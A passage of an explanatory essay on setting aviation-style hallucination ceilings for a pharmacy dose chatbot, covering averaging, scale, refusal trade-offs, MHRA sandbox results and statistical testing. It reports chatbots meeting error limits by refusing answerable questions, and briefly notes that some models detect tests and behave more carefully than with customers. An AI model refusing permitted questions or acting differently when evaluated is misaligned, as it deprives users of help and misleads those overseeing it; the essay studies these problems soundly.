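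Carmakers avoid this multiplication. Under their safety standard, as Lohn describes it, engineers grade the severity of a failure, the likelihood of the situation and the driver's ability to control it, then look up the required safety level in a table. Coarse grades may imply less false precision than a product of five guesses, but someone still has to assign a failure rate to each level.

The FAA allows a manufacturer that started from cautious assumptions to collect data in service and relax them later, for instance by lengthening the interval between system checks. A regulator could likewise start with u and a at 1, and loosen the ceiling once the pharmacy had good evidence that customers catch wrong doses.

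### Averaging over harmless questions

Aviation regulators don't let a manufacturer average a landing hazard over hours of cruising. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to average wrong doses over answers that don't involve doses. Suppose dose questions make up 1 percent of traffic. If B applied to the average answer, the ceiling on dose questions would rise a hundredfold to 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,500. Anyone who asked about a dose would run a hundred times the risk that the regulator meant to allow. The developer could loosen the ceiling further by adding features that attract more questions unrelated to doses.

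So only answers in which the failure condition can arise should count, which also limits N. On an airplane, many catastrophic failure conditions threaten the same flight, so they have to share one budget. But a wrong dose and a missed drug interaction usually arise in answers to different questions, so each group of answers can have the whole of B. If a regulator divided B by the number of rows in the hazard assessment, the ceiling would be needlessly strict.

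The argument against averaging also applies within each group of questions. Questions about infants may be 1 percent of dose questions, so an average over all dose questions would hide errors on those too. But if the regulator keeps dividing the groups, each will soon contain too few questions to test. A reasonable rule is to divide only where the likely harm changes sharply, which would give questions about infants their own ceiling but probably not questions about left-handed adults.

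### A billion answers a day

A fleet of 5,000 airplanes, five times the size of the one in the earlier example, would fly 3 × 10⁸ hours over its life. A chatbot service that gives a billion answers a day reaches 3 × 10⁸ answers in about seven hours. A billion a day is realistic, since ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

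If 1 percent of a billion daily answers are about doses, that is ten million a day. At the calculated ceiling, 67 of them would give the wrong maximum daily dose. If all ten failure conditions were at their ceilings, one person a day would be seriously harmed, which sounds much worse than "once in ten million answers".

Aviation's verbal definitions and numerical limits also diverge at the chatbot's scale. "Extremely remote" means a few times in the life of the whole fleet, which for a fleet of ordinary size is within about an order of magnitude of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The chatbot would give 7.3 billion dose answers over two years. Limiting serious harm from wrong daily maximums to five cases in that time would require a ceiling of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 15 times stricter than the one derived above.

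The budget could apply per answer, per user or in total. A cap on the total is appealing because it limits the number of people hurt, but it would have odd effects. If more people consulted the chatbot instead of guessing, the chatbot's total would rise even as fewer people overdosed overall. A small service with 1,000 dose answers a day could get about one in 220 daily maximums wrong and stay within the same five cases. A large developer could also divide its service into several products and claim a separate allowance for each.

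A limit per answer gives everyone who asks a question the same protection, whichever service they use, but a person's annual risk rises with the number of questions they ask. UNU's figure of over 700 million weekly ChatGPT users works out at about 25 messages per user per week, or 1,300 a year. If 13 of those concern doses and B is 10⁻⁷, the user's annual risk of serious harm is about one in 770,000. For a person with many prescriptions who asks five dose questions a day, the annual risk is about one in 5,500. Exposure also tends to grow. In a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that users sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up.

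American rules for space launches deal with both problems by setting two limits. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists them as one in 10,000 per launch for the public as a whole and one in a million for the most endangered individual. Something similar would suit chatbots. The binding limit should probably be per answer, with B low enough to protect the heaviest users the developer can foresee. The total across all users also needs watching, because one bad update could hurt many people in a day, but it would work better as a trigger for investigation than as a cap.

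### Where the tolerated rate could come from

Evidence can in principle determine u, a and s, but B is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. There are several ways to anchor that judgment.

The method closest to aviation's starts from harm that already happens. Zamalloa-Chion notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants a power plant to add less than 0.1 percent to the existing risks of early death and cancer. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 of the dosing decisions people make without a chatbot ends in serious harm. An allowance of 0.1 percent would put B at 10⁻⁸, while one-tenth, the share in the Concorde calculation, would put it at 10⁻⁶. The regulator would also need to know how many dosing decisions people make, but most of these decisions leave no record.

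Risks tolerated in other fields give only a wide range. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, British regulators tolerate at most a one in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers in large industrial plants, while the target is one in a million. If serious harm counted the same as death, the risk to the average chatbot user above would be close to that target, and the risk to the heavy user would be well over it. Workers, however, have training and get paid for the risk.

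The regulator could also base the ceiling on human performance. If pharmacists who answered the same questions by telephone misstated one daily maximum in 20,000 (again an invented figure), the regulator could adopt that rate as the ceiling and skip the formula. This works only if customers are as likely to notice and follow a pharmacist's error as a chatbot's, and if the errors are about equally large. The advantage of this method is that testers can put the same questions to pharmacists and chatbots.

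The comparison still favors the chatbot in one respect. Lohn points out that the diversity of human operators gives some protection against all of them failing in the same way, and a single model lacks that protection. On the other hand, a customer at midnight may be choosing between the chatbot and a guess, so a chatbot somewhat worse than a pharmacist could still prevent overdoses. Human performance seems the best starting point where professionals already do the task, but the regulator would need a reason to set a limit stricter or looser than the human rate.

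A third approach compares costs with benefits. Many safety regulators want risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reductions cost too much for what they achieve. Suppose checking each dose against an official database costs one cent per answer. If the check prevents one serious harm per million answers, each prevented harm costs $10,000, which almost anyone would pay. If serious harm is already down to one in 100 million answers, preventing each case costs at least $1 million, and the decision is harder.

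Scale matters in this reasoning because much of the cost of a good database check is in building it, so the cost per answer falls as traffic grows. A service with a billion answers a day can afford a stricter B than a single pharmacy can, and a regulator could fairly require one. The drawback is that the developer supplies most of the cost estimates.

### Whether harm rises in step with errors

The formula assumes that halving the hallucination rate halves the harm. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant experiment, though on simulated driverless cars, not language models. In the experiment, a "hallucination" is false information about the car's surroundings, such as detecting a vehicle that doesn't exist or missing one that does. The simulated car had to cross a road on which five other vehicles had the right of way.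 The researchers ran the crossing 8,695 times without injected hallucinations and 9,661 times with the injection software switched on, at probabilities from 1 to 50 percent.

About 1 percent of the ordinary runs ended in a collision. Compared with those runs, the odds of a collision were 0.64 times as high at a hallucination probability of 1 percent, 1.00 at 5 percent, 2.36 at 10 percent, 3.47 at 25 percent and 8.53 at 50 percent. The results at 1 and 5 percent were not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

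The experiment was too small to show that rare hallucinations are harmless, though its results suggest this at face value. If they were harmless, ceilings could be much looser than the formula implies. Each probability had just under 2,000 runs, and one would expect only 20 to 25 collisions in that many runs anyway, so a small increase could easily go unseen.

The comparison to ordinary runs also seems flawed. In half of the injection settings, the software decided randomly at the start of each run whether a hallucination would last the whole run. Averaged over the five probabilities, that should have happened in about 18 percent of these runs. Yet the smallest gap between the car and other traffic shrank by an average of 1.73 meters, from 8.62. Even if every hallucination had reduced the gap to zero, the average would have fallen by less than 1.6 meters. Switching on the injection software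 probably changed the driving in some other way.

Comparing the five probabilities with each other avoids that problem, and the results look more regular. A straight line that starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.15 per percentage point passes within the margin of error of all five. This modestly supports the assumption that harm rises in proportion to errors.

The relationship is only modest because the probabilities mix two exposure units. In half of the settings, the software decided at random once per run whether to hallucinate. In the other half, it decided again in every control cycle, about 69 times a second. A probability of 1 percent per run means one run in a hundred, but at 1 percent per cycle a hallucination is almost certain within ten seconds. Even 1 percent is about 1,500 times the ceiling worked out for wrong doses, so the relationship would have to hold at probabilities far below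 any the researchers tested.

The kind of hallucination mattered about as much as its frequency. Failing to detect a vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.20, while misjudging every vehicle's distance by the same proportion had no statistically significant effect. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23. When the error affected only the third vehicle in line, collisions were less likely than in ordinary runs. The formula includes these differences in s, which is therefore an average over the system's mix of errors. An update to the pharmacy's chatbot could hurt more people without changing the rate of wrong doses, if the wrong doses had been slightly too low and were now far too high.

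## Refusals and omissions as a way to meet a ceiling

A developer could bring the pharmacy's chatbot under a ceiling on wrong doses by having it refuse more questions, without making it any better at answering questions about medicines. If it told every customer to ask a pharmacist, it would never state a wrong dose, but it would be useless. A more sensible approach is to refuse only the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

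### The arithmetic of refusing

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off with two quantities. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. In one common method, the model drafts an answer, a separate program estimates how likely it is to be right, and the system withholds the answer if the estimate is below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the estimates are any good, also lowers risk.

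Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 dose questions and the developer sorts its draft answers by estimated confidence. Among the 5,000 most confident answers, 0.1 percent are wrong. The error rate is 1 percent in the next 3,000, 10 percent in the next 1,500 and 40 percent in the last 500.

| Answers withheld | Share of questions answered | Error rate among answers given | Wrong answers per 10,000 questions asked | Right answers withheld |
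|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.85% | 385 | 0 |
| Least confident 500 | 95% | 1.95% | 185 | 300 |
| Least confident 2,000 | 80% | 0.44% | 35 | 1,650 |
| Least confident 5,000 | 50% | 0.10% | 5 | 4,620 |

Each further group of refusals loses more right answers for every error it prevents. The first 500 refusals lose 1.5 right answers per error prevented, the next 1,500 lose nine, and the last 3,000 lose 99. A ceiling on false statements alone doesn't count these lost answers, so the developer has no reason to stop adding refusals. Even at 50 percent coverage, the error rate is about 150 times the ceiling of one in 150,000 worked out earlier.

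Zhang and colleagues point out that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate if the rate counts every question asked. If the chatbot refused a random half of its questions, its wrong answers would fall from 385 to about 193 per 10,000 questions, but each answer it gave would still have a 3.85 percent chance of being wrong. The ceiling should therefore apply to wrong answers as a share of answers given.

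In real models, errors per question can fall much more than the error rate among answers given. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini refused 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini refused 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong, so it lost few right answers by refusing. Errors per question fell by about two-thirds, but the error rate among answers given fell only from 76 to 54 percent, which means an answer from the newer model was still more likely to be wrong than right.

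In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, two models each gave correct descriptions for 38.8 percent of the questions. One hallucinated on 30.0 percent and the other on 58.7 percent, entirely because the first refused more often.

### SmartGuideline in the British sandbox

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a program in which companies test AI products together with the regulator. One of these products, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, answers clinicians' questions from national clinical guidelines. It pairs a retriever with a language model and withholds the answer if it finds too little information.

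According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, SmartGuideline produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests. A hallucination is major if it could plausibly mislead a clinical decision. In 35 of the tests (10.5 percent), however, SmartGuideline wrongly refused to answer, although the information was available. The baseline model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, produced six major hallucinations in 80 tests (7.5 percent) and no wrongful refusals. MHRA calls the wrongful refusals "omissions", but that word is more useful for information missing from an answer the system gave.

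SmartGuideline's result was perfect under a ceiling on hallucinations alone, but a program that replied "insufficient information" to all 333 questions would have done equally well. MHRA thinks the refusals were probably a side effect of extreme safeguards against hallucination. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller experiment. GPT-4o with added instructions on when to abstain did not hallucinate in a 50-item test, but it refused 10 percent of the items it could have answered.

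Wrongful refusals can fall without hallucinations rising, though. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a later test with 436 answers from each system. By then, AutoMedica had added drug data from the British National Formulary, a standard reference for prescribers. SmartGuideline again had no hallucinations, and its wrongful refusals were down to five (1.1 percent). GPT-4o had 23 hallucinations (5.3 percent) and failed to respond three times. Some of SmartGuideline's remaining refusals depended on wording. It could list the "signs" that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no response when asked about "referral criteria".

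In 12 of GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations, the information was correct but the source did not support it, so the 5.3 percent figure overstates how often its answers were false. The two MHRA publications also report different sizes for the first test. The earlier one gives 333 SmartGuideline tests and the later one gives 413. The difference equals the number of GPT-4o tests, so someone may have counted those twice.

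The later report gives refusals the lowest severity score. MHRA reasons that a clinician who gets no information has nothing to base a decision on, so there is "no associated clinical risk". This is reasonable for a doctor who can open the guideline, but less so for a customer at midnight who may have no other source. Participants in MHRA's workshop wanted thresholds for acceptable hallucination rates, but they also thought that missing information could sometimes do as much harm as a hallucination, especially if the clinician doesn't know it is missing. That concern applies more to omissions than to refusals, because a doctor who reads "I can't answer" knows to look elsewhere, but wouldn't know to do so after reading a treatment plan that left out its kidney warning.

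### Why models guess

Without a ceiling, developers have an incentive to favor models that guess over models that admit ignorance, because they choose and tune models partly by test scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a one in 365 chance of a point, while a model that admits ignorance has none. Of ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

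The argument assumes that graders mark every answer right or wrong and that developers try to maximize the score. It is hard to dispute under those assumptions, but it doesn't show how much of current models' hallucination comes from test scores.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that it loses t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence it should have before answering. If t is 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and answering raises the model's expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 percent. The ratio is the same in the pharmacy example, where refusing the group with a 10 percent error rate gives up nine right answers for each error prevented. If the chatbot had to meet the one in 150,000 ceiling on each answer, the penalty would be about 150,000 points. The regulator would in effect be treating one wrong dose as equal to the loss of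 about 150,000 right ones, and might reconsider the ceiling if that seems excessive.

In a follow-up experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and refuse whenever their two answers disagreed. The scores imply that wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 28 to 9 percent of questions, while right answers fell from 71 to 61 percent. The safer system would therefore score ten points lower on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

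When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the same precaution improved all four models' scores. But at penalties of three and nine points, every model without the precaution scored below zero. A model that refused every question would have scored higher, so penalties for error can also reward a useless system.

### Theoretical lower bounds

Some theorists have tried to prove that a model can't avoid hallucination if it keeps answering. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper has such a result for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to become chatbots. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthdays. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that the facts follow no pattern, and that the model is calibrated, which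 roughly means that its probabilities match how often statements occur.

Later training can break calibration, so the bound doesn't carry over to a finished chatbot. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, published a broader result in May that does not need calibration. Their "innovation rate" is the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, and U the number of possible statements missing from the training data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

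hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K ÷ (δ × U))

If K is a million, U is a trillion and δ is 1 percent, the bracket equals 0.9999. A model that goes beyond its training data 10 percent of the time would then almost certainly hallucinate nearly 10 percent of the time. More training data would not remove the problem as long as the model kept producing new statements.

Das and Srivastava assume that true statements are very rare among all possible statements, that every training statement is true, and that the model generates text without a prompt. They also assume that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. This last assumption seems much too strong for a modern chatbot. Thousands of medicine leaflets in the training data, for example, are good evidence that "take with water" is more likely to be true of a new tablet than "take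 with bleach".

Das and Srivastava found that the two rates moved closely together, but their experiment used very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and counted a text as a "hallucination" if a judge did not accept it as a review. They also suggest that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination while innovation continues. The theorem gives a regulator no usable minimum for a chatbot, but it supports having the pharmacy's chatbot copy maximum doses from an official database and refuse when there is no entry.

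### The accuracy paradox

Even a chatbot that rarely refuses and rarely errs might not be safer. Li, Yi and Chen (2026) argue in *Accuracy paradox* that regulators who rely too heavily on accuracy may worsen the harm from hallucination. One of their reasons is that users check a more accurate system less often, which makes its remaining errors more dangerous. They do not object to improving accuracy itself.

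In the formula for the ceiling, u, the chance that a customer misses an error, therefore rises as the error rate falls. For example, if an update cuts wrong doses from 1 percent of answers to 0.2 percent, but the share of errors that customers miss rises from 10 to 60 percent, the share of answers with an unnoticed wrong dose rises from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

But this effect is limited. With the earlier inputs, even complete trust would raise the harm per answer less than sevenfold, so a tenfold cut in errors would still reduce harm, provided the remaining errors were no more dangerous.

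The other part of the argument is harder to answer. Li and colleagues note that output can be "not inaccurate" but still mislead through selective emphasis, oversimplification or hidden advertising. The pharmacy's chatbot could truthfully recommend an expensive branded painkiller without mentioning that an identical generic costs a third as much, and no ceiling on false statements would catch the omission. Li and colleagues also contend that accuracy targets push developers toward fluent, confident wording. That is less convincing where the test compares each dose with an official source, because a wrong dose would fail however confidently it was worded.

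### Paired limits

The natural remedy is to limit refusals and omissions as well, and to classify each by its consequences. Aviation classifies the loss of a function separately from misleading output, as with the windshear system. Losing the function is often less dangerous, but an engineer can conclude this only after considering what the crew would do without it.

The pharmacy's hazard assessment could be extended in the same way.

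| Function | False statement | Refusal | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the maximum dose | Hazardous: the customer takes an overdose | Usually minor: the customer reads the label or phones | Hazardous: the answer leaves out the lower limit for people with liver disease |
| Check whether medicines interact | Hazardous: the customer combines warfarin and ibuprofen | Major: the customer skips a medicine they need | Hazardous: the answer covers one interaction and leaves out a worse one |
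| Respond to warning signs | Hazardous: the chatbot calls black stools harmless | Hazardous: a customer with internal bleeding waits until morning | Hazardous: the answer lists causes but doesn't advise urgent care |

The wording of a refusal affects its severity class. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model directs users to reliable information. For a customer with black stools, "call an emergency number now" is a far safer refusal than "I can't discuss medical topics".

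A refusal can also have a rarer and worse outcome, which needs its own entry. Suppose a fifth of the customers who are refused a maximum dose guess instead, one guess in 50 is a dangerous overdose, and 1 percent of those overdoses cause serious harm. If this is one of the ten failure conditions that share the earlier budget, the ceiling on refusals is:

10⁻⁷ ÷ (10 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.01) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

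That is one refusal in 4,000 dose questions. The inputs are invented, but they show that even a visible, usually harmless failure may need a fairly strict limit.

Whether to count this harm against the chatbot is debatable. A customer who guesses after a refusal may be no worse off than if the chatbot had never existed, whereas pilots rely on their instruments from takeoff. The case for counting the harm is stronger if the pharmacy closes its telephone line because it has a chatbot.

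Setting limits on both errors and refusals also doesn't make a model good enough to meet them. Statistical methods can choose a refusal threshold that keeps errors below a set rate, but the model may then exceed its refusal limit. The developer would have to improve the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to refuse had an advantage over a good external filter mainly because they answered better, with very little of the advantage coming from better choices about which questions to refuse. If the developer can't improve the answers enough, the regulator has to loosen a limit or forbid the function.

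Omissions are the hardest of the three to count, because any answer leaves out almost everything. For a question about a maximum dose, the regulator could require the answer to include the warnings on the official label and count each missing one. For an open question such as "why does my back hurt?", experts would first have to agree on what a good answer must contain, and they might not think to include the price of the generic.

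## Showing that a system meets its ceiling

Once a regulator has set ceilings on wrong doses, refusals and omissions, the developer has to show that the pharmacy's chatbot stays below them. The obvious way is to ask it many questions and count the failures. This works well for loose ceilings, but strict ones require asking a very large number of questions and marking all the answers.

### How many answers a test needs

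If a chatbot's true error rate is p, the chance that it gives n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Suppose a tester sees n answers and no errors. The highest error rate that is still plausible is the one at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance. For small rates, this "95 percent upper bound" is about:

3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 99 percent confidence, the multiplier becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the same two multipliers for safety software in industrial plants.

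| Ceiling | Error-free answers for 95% confidence | Error-free answers for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 150,000 (the wrong-dose ceiling) | 450,000 | 690,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Small tests prove less than they seem to. SmartGuideline, the British system for clinicians, gave 436 answers without a hallucination in its later test, but by this rule its true hallucination rate could still be as high as 0.7 percent, or about one in 145.

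The test can also fail systems that meet the ceiling. A chatbot whose true error rate is half the wrong-dose ceiling has only a 22 percent chance of giving 450,000 answers without an error. Even at a tenth of the ceiling, it would fail about one time in four. The regulator could allow one error and lengthen the test to about 711,000 answers, which gives the same 95 percent confidence. The chatbot at a tenth of the ceiling would then pass 92 percent of the time.

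Repeated attempts create the opposite problem, because they make it easier to pass by luck. A chatbot exactly at the ceiling has a 5 percent chance of passing each attempt. If the developer can make a trivial change and try again, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 64 percent. A regulator would therefore need to know about the failed attempts too.

### What the rule assumes

The 3 ÷ n rule holds only if the test questions are drawn independently from the mix of questions the chatbot gets in real use, and the system doesn't change. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the mix in the test, because a very similar one may not be good enough. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. Only one particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The operating records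 look perfect because they contain no such combination, but a new customer whose inputs occasionally include it will see regular failures.

Some dependencies are hard to find even when people look for them. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that mishandles February 29. If started on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure through February 28, 2020, and failed the next day.

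The pharmacy's equivalent might be a newly approved medicine, or a customer who pastes in a foreign leaflet. No tester can list every such case in advance. Sampling real customers' questions is the best protection, but it covers only what customers have asked so far.

It is hard to keep questions independent when a test needs 450,000 of them. A tester might write 4,500 and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the chatbot tends to get all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more evidence than 4,500 independent questions would. That supports a ceiling of one in 1,500, a hundred times looser than the regulator wanted.

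The statistics apply only if the software starts each test with nothing left over from the last one. Ladkin and Littlewood allow a whole sequence of inputs, from one restart to the next, to count as a single input, and for a chatbot the natural sequence is a conversation. If customers usually ask about doses after several other questions, the tester should run whole conversations and count each one once. Ladkin and Littlewood also require the software to be deterministic. Many chatbots are not, but this matters less because the tester can draw an answer at random as well as a question, and the arithmetic stays the same.

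Testing AI also poses a problem that testing aircraft doesn't, because some language models can detect when they are being tested. If a model answers more carefully in tests than it does for customers, the measured rate won't apply to real use. Testers can probably make a test harder to detect by using real questions, with the spelling mistakes left in, instead of a tidy list.

### Butler and Finelli's case against testing

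Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, argued in 1993 that testing cannot show that software achieves the very low failure rates needed in aviation. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails about once in ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. A proper test would take longer, because one failure is very weak evidence about a rate.

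Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Developers who patch each hallucination that testers report face the same problem, because testing seldom turns up the ones that remain. Daniels and Tudor add that 10,000 hours with no failures is much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten repairs, even though neither program has a known defect at the end.

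Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. The table gives their expected test times for the same target, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in real use | Expected time to the first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
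| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They did not think this would help much. A flight control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, and nobody can slow it down. Slow systems also tend to need more computing time for each input. But they were writing about real-time control, and a language model fits the exception rather well. A customer may ask about a dose only once a year, while a developer can run thousands of copies of the model at once.

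Suppose an answer takes ten seconds and the developer runs 1,000 copies of the model. The 450,000 answers for the wrong-dose ceiling would take 75 minutes. Three billion answers would take nearly a year, or three and a half days with 100,000 copies. At a tenth of a cent per answer, the smaller test would cost $450 and the larger one $3 million. These speeds and prices are only illustrative, but they make it hard to argue that testing language models would take too long to be practical.

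Butler and Finelli's exception also requires someone to decide whether each answer is correct, which is now the main difficulty for a language model.

### The work of grading

If a pharmacist needs two minutes to check an answer, checking 450,000 answers takes 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half years of full-time work. A developer would naturally have an automatic grader check the answers first and send only the suspicious ones to the pharmacist.

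Automatic graders raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 0.1 percent of answers are wrong, and the grader catches all of them but also flags 1 percent of the correct ones. In 100,000 answers, it flags 100 wrong answers and 999 correct ones, so only about one flag in eleven marks an error. For a chatbot exactly at the wrong-dose ceiling, only about one flag in 1,500 would mark an error.

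| Error-free answers required | Expert hours to check every answer | Expert hours to check only flagged answers (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 450,000 | 15,000 | 150 |
| 3 billion | 100 million | 1 million |

False alarms therefore cost money without ruining the test, at least down to the wrong-dose ceiling. A developer can pay for 150 hours of a pharmacist's time, but a pharmacist who has dismissed 1,500 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one.

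Errors the grader misses do more damage, because nobody looks at those answers again. If the grader catches half of the wrong doses, the developer needs 900,000 answers instead of 450,000 to support the same ceiling. The developer also has to know what share the grader catches, and can estimate it by planting wrong answers. If the grader catches all of 300 planted errors, then by the 3 ÷ n rule it probably misses no more than 1 percent of errors like those. But a model's own mistakes may be subtler than planted ones, and a grader built on a similar model may make the same ones.

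Ladkin and Littlewood require that every failure be detected, with no false positives. Human experts can't meet that standard. A pharmacist who misjudges one answer in 1,000 has an error rate 150 times the chatbot's ceiling.

Answers about maximum doses are easier to grade than most because an official database contains the right figure. A program can compare the chatbot's figure with the official one, leaving little for the pharmacist to do. But if the program is reliable enough to certify the chatbot, the developer should probably also run it on every live answer. Live checking is a bit harder because the system has to work out which medicine the user means from a description like "the white ones for my back", whereas a tester already knows. For open questions, such as whether a set of symptoms needs a doctor, no such database exists, so experts have to spend hours grading the answers.

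### Starting with fewer customers

A developer needs less evidence if the chatbot starts with few customers. Suppose the chatbot has given 30,000 error-free dose answers in testing, and the pharmacy expects another 30,000 in the first month. At 95 percent confidence, the expected number of wrong daily maximums that month is at most three. If one wrong dose in 670 causes serious harm, as estimated earlier, the chance of a serious injury that month is at most about one in 220.

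If the month passes without an error, the record doubles to 60,000 answers, and the pharmacy can serve another 60,000 with the same upper limit on expected errors. Four such stages would take the record past 450,000. Under this plan, customers bear some of the risk of testing, which they don't when the developer does all the testing in advance. The plan also depends on the pharmacy learning of every wrong dose, and any update to the model restarts the count.

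### What aviation does instead of measuring software

For complex software, aviation regulators rely on development assurance instead of a failure rate. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* defines this as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation. Engineers can test everything in a simple system, but the FAA accepts that they may be unable to identify all the states of a complex one, or that there may be too many to test.

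For software, the main guidance is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the standards organization RTCA and its European counterpart published in 2011. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reports that the 1992 version expanded the set of software levels and based them on the worst effect faulty software could have on an aircraft. Level A is the strictest, and level E carries no requirements.

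*DO-178C Guidance*, from the software-testing company Rapita Systems, lists how many objectives the developer must meet at each level and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the program.

| Software level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | As level B, and tests show that each condition in a decision can change the result |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | As level C, and every decision in the program takes every possible outcome |
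| C | Major | 62 | As level D, and every statement in the program runs at least once, with tests of abnormal inputs |
| D | Minor | 26 | Tests cover every requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

Rapita's original table also gives a failure rate for each level, such as 10⁻⁹ for level A and 10⁻⁷ for level B. Tables like this are common but misleading. Daniels and Tudor quote DO-178C, which states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The mistake is easy to make because severity determines both the failure-rate limit and the software level. A catastrophic failure condition has a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and software that could cause it must meet level A. It doesn't follow that level A software fails once in a billion hours, and nobody has measured whether it does.

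Engineers disagree about whether this is coherent. In an email discussion among safety specialists, *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, Spriggs (2015) pointed out that the DO-178 requirements depend on the severity of the risk, not its probability. Another participant, Mike Ellims, recalled FAA certification officials telling him that the 10⁻⁹ figure applied only to hardware, because they did not believe anyone could reliably calculate a rate for software. Peter Ladkin objected that the regulation limits the whole failure condition. If either a hardware or a software fault can bring the airplane down, and the total must stay below 10⁻⁹, the software's share must stay below it too.

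Ladkin's logic seems right. In practice, regulators count the part of the risk they can estimate and control the rest through careful development. That is defensible for an airplane, where worn valves and broken wires make up much of the risk. It would be much less useful for a chatbot, because almost all of its wrong doses come from the software, and a calculation that left software out would include hardly any risk to compare with the ceiling.

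DO-178C leaves unstated much of the argument for why its development assurance objectives make software safe enough, and Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct that argument for the FAA. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA, the European regulator, will not accept development assurance and quality assurance as the only protection against a common cause that disables all of an airplane's flight controls.

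A language model can't meaningfully meet the DO-178C objectives. Under the standard, engineers trace each requirement to particular lines of code and each line back to a requirement. Nobody can point to the lines that make a model state the right dose of acetaminophen, because that behavior comes from billions of numbers learned in training. Test coverage means little for the same reason. A single question may run almost every statement in the program, and the next may still get a wrong answer. The conventional parts of the pharmacy's system could meet such a standard, including the dose database, the code that converts milligrams to tablets and the rule that triggers a refusal.

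### Aviation's rules for machine learning

Aviation authorities take much the same view of machine learning. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* still requires that AI be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation.

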